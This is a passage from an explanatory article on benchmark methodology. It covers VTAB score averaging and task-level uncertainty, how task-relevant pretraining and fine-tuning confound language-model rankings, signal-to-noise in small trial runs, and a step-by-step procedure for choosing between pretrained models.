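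The ranking also depended on how scores were averaged. When Longjohn and colleagues rescaled each task's scores by the lowest and highest on that task, the second of the two networks took the lead. They also averaged each network's rank on the 19 tasks instead of its accuracy, which gives a narrow win as much weight as a wide one. The rotation network, which was sixth by average accuracy and six points behind the network trained on labels, then tied with it.

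The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. VTAB's score is defined so that the 19 tasks are a sample from a much larger collection, and this usually adds far more uncertainty. If s is the standard deviation across the 19 tasks of the difference in score between two networks, the standard error of the average difference is s/√19.

In the results published by Zhai and colleagues, the top two networks differ by an average of 0.6 points, with an s of 3.5. The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3, several times wider than the one for test images. The network trained on labels and the one trained on rotation differ by an average of 6.0 points, but s is 13.7 because each is much better than the other on some tasks. The interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, so even a six-point lead on VTAB is weak evidence about which of these two would do better on a new set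 of tasks. The calculation is rough because Zhai and colleagues picked the tasks by hand and several of them use the same images.

### Preparing language models equally

VTAB's rule against pretraining on the evaluation tasks is hard to apply to language models because developers often choose pretraining data with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes researchers doing this openly. They compare a sample of web documents with benchmark examples, train a classifier to predict how similar the remaining documents are to those examples, and pretrain on the closest ones. Even the closest documents are only moderately similar to any example, so the method does not amount to copying the test. But a score on those benchmarks no longer measures how the model does on tasks its developers had not planned for.

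Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on data relevant to a benchmark's task. They distinguish this from leakage, in which the model sees the test questions themselves. They do not consider training on the test task malpractice, but they argue that one family of models may look better than another only because it has had more of this training. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them.

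Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this remedy on a large scale. Benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, training every model identically, and found that the resulting rankings agreed much better. The Paper Notes website's summary of the paper gives the average τ between benchmarks as 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after, so the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%.

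The same summary reports that equal fine-tuning restored the link between perplexity and downstream performance. If so, pretraining loss sometimes fails as a predictor because the models being compared were not fine-tuned equally, and it may better predict what a model can learn than how it performs on release.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the table of scores became "essentially rank one" after fine-tuning. Multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark gives nearly every score in the table, so a single average for each model would lose little information. The VTAB results are very different, even though Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned every network in the same way. One possible reason is that the VTAB networks learned from very different pretraining tasks, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token.

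Zhang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model before testing it when the goal is to estimate what it can achieve after adaptation. They still consider direct tests useful for models that people will use without fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

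Their alternative needs only one labelled example. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the task's format. They then have the model answer each benchmark question many times and reward the answers that match its majority answer, without showing it the correct ones. The choice of labelled example changed the accuracy by less than 1%. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of MATH500, and the models did almost equally well on the other half.

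Wang and Heckel applied this method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published tests, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27.07%. After all the models were trained on the benchmark's questions with reinforcement learning, the difference almost vanished, although a version trained on the answers of a stronger model kept its lead. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity with the task. Their results show that the base model needs little training to catch up, but anyone who uses the models without that training still gets the full benefit of the published versions.

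### Signal and noise in small trial runs

Language-model developers often pick a dataset by training small models on each candidate and assuming that the best small model points to the best large one. A benchmark suits this purpose if it ranks small and large models in the same order. Heineman and colleagues measure this by decision accuracy. For two datasets a and b, let s_a and s_b be the small models, m_a and m_b the large ones, and B a model's benchmark score:

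decision accuracy = share of pairs (a, b) where sign(B(s_a) − B(s_b)) = sign(B(m_a) − B(m_b))

The data come from DataDecide, a collection by Magnusson and colleagues of models trained on 25 text datasets, at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs to compare, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Heineman and colleagues define two quantities to explain why some benchmarks do better than others. Signal is the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score across models. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average score. Suppose the models score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and a typical model also averages 45%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over its last few checkpoints. The signal is 10/45 = 0.22, the noise is 0.9/45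 = 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11.

Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it. A benchmark helps distinguish between models only when the spread of their scores is large relative to how much each score varies.

Heineman and colleagues also compared each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers. The decision accuracies below measure how well models with 150 million parameters predict the order of models with one billion.

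| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |

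On GSM8K, where small models solve hardly any problems, the usual score was slightly worse than a coin toss for choosing a dataset.

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, but the formula uses the same measure for small and large models. The 95.3% on MBPP therefore shows that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte, not that they predict which large model will write more working programs.

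A smaller benchmark can be better for this purpose. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratio, gave a decision accuracy 2.6% higher than the full test did. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints also raised decision accuracy, from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may be a sign of poor questions. They report that 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. An overlap of about seven would be expected by chance, so this evidence is weak. Dropping noisy subjects also changes what the benchmark covers. A developer who needs a model for law still needs the law questions, even if small models answer them erratically.

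### Testing whether a ranking carries over

The most direct check on a benchmark is whether its ranking of models holds on other data. Zhai and colleagues ran this check on VTAB and report that its rankings were more likely to carry over to new tasks than those of the Visual Decathlon, an earlier set of ten image tasks.

*SHELF* (2026) describes a stricter version of this check. SHELF is an artificial benchmark for library cataloguing. The researchers compared its ranking of 24 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with rankings on two collections of real records. The rankings had already agreed well when the models assigned subjects to texts directly. Before trying three other forms of the task, the researchers published a rule for success. The rank correlation had to be at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, on both real collections and for at least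 three of the four forms.

All eight comparisons passed the threshold, a rank correlation of 0.6, even when the researchers removed three weak models that could have inflated the correlations. The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.6 puts only about 71% of pairs of models in the right order. But the researchers set it in advance, so they could not lower it after seeing the results.

### A procedure for choosing tasks

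The following steps combine these precautions for a team choosing between pretrained models.

1. Name the decision. Choosing one of five networks for a set of wildlife cameras requires a reliable ranking of those five. Deciding whether the chosen network is accurate enough to replace a human observer requires its absolute accuracy on the cameras' own pictures.

2. Sample tasks from the intended use. List the jobs the model will do, with a weight for how much each one matters, and draw from that list instead of starting from whatever public datasets are available. Count tasks that use the same images as one source of evidence. If two models differ from task to task as much as VTAB's top two did, narrowing the 95% interval to one point either way takes about 47 tasks. With fewer tasks, only larger differences are worth acting on.

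3. Fix the adaptation method. Use the method, number of labels and tuning effort that the team can afford after making its choice, and give every candidate the same training data. Look for scores at chance level, because they may mean that fine-tuning failed and the candidate needs different settings.

4. Check for ceilings and leakage. Compare the candidates with the best known result on each task and with a model trained from scratch. If all of them are near the best result, use fewer labels or a harder task. Search the pretraining data for the test examples. If the developer has not released that data, write some new examples and see whether the scores drop.

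5. Report the result on every task, with its uncertainty. Give one interval for the limited number of test examples and another for the limited number of tasks, and repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Recalculate the average under other reasonable weights. If the winner changes, tell whoever makes the decision which weights favour which model.

6. Hold some tasks back. Choose the model without looking at them, and write down beforehand what result would confirm the choice. Then test the chosen model and the runner-up on these tasks once. If the runner-up wins clearly, the original tasks probably favoured the chosen model by luck or design, and the team needs new held-back tasks before it chooses again.
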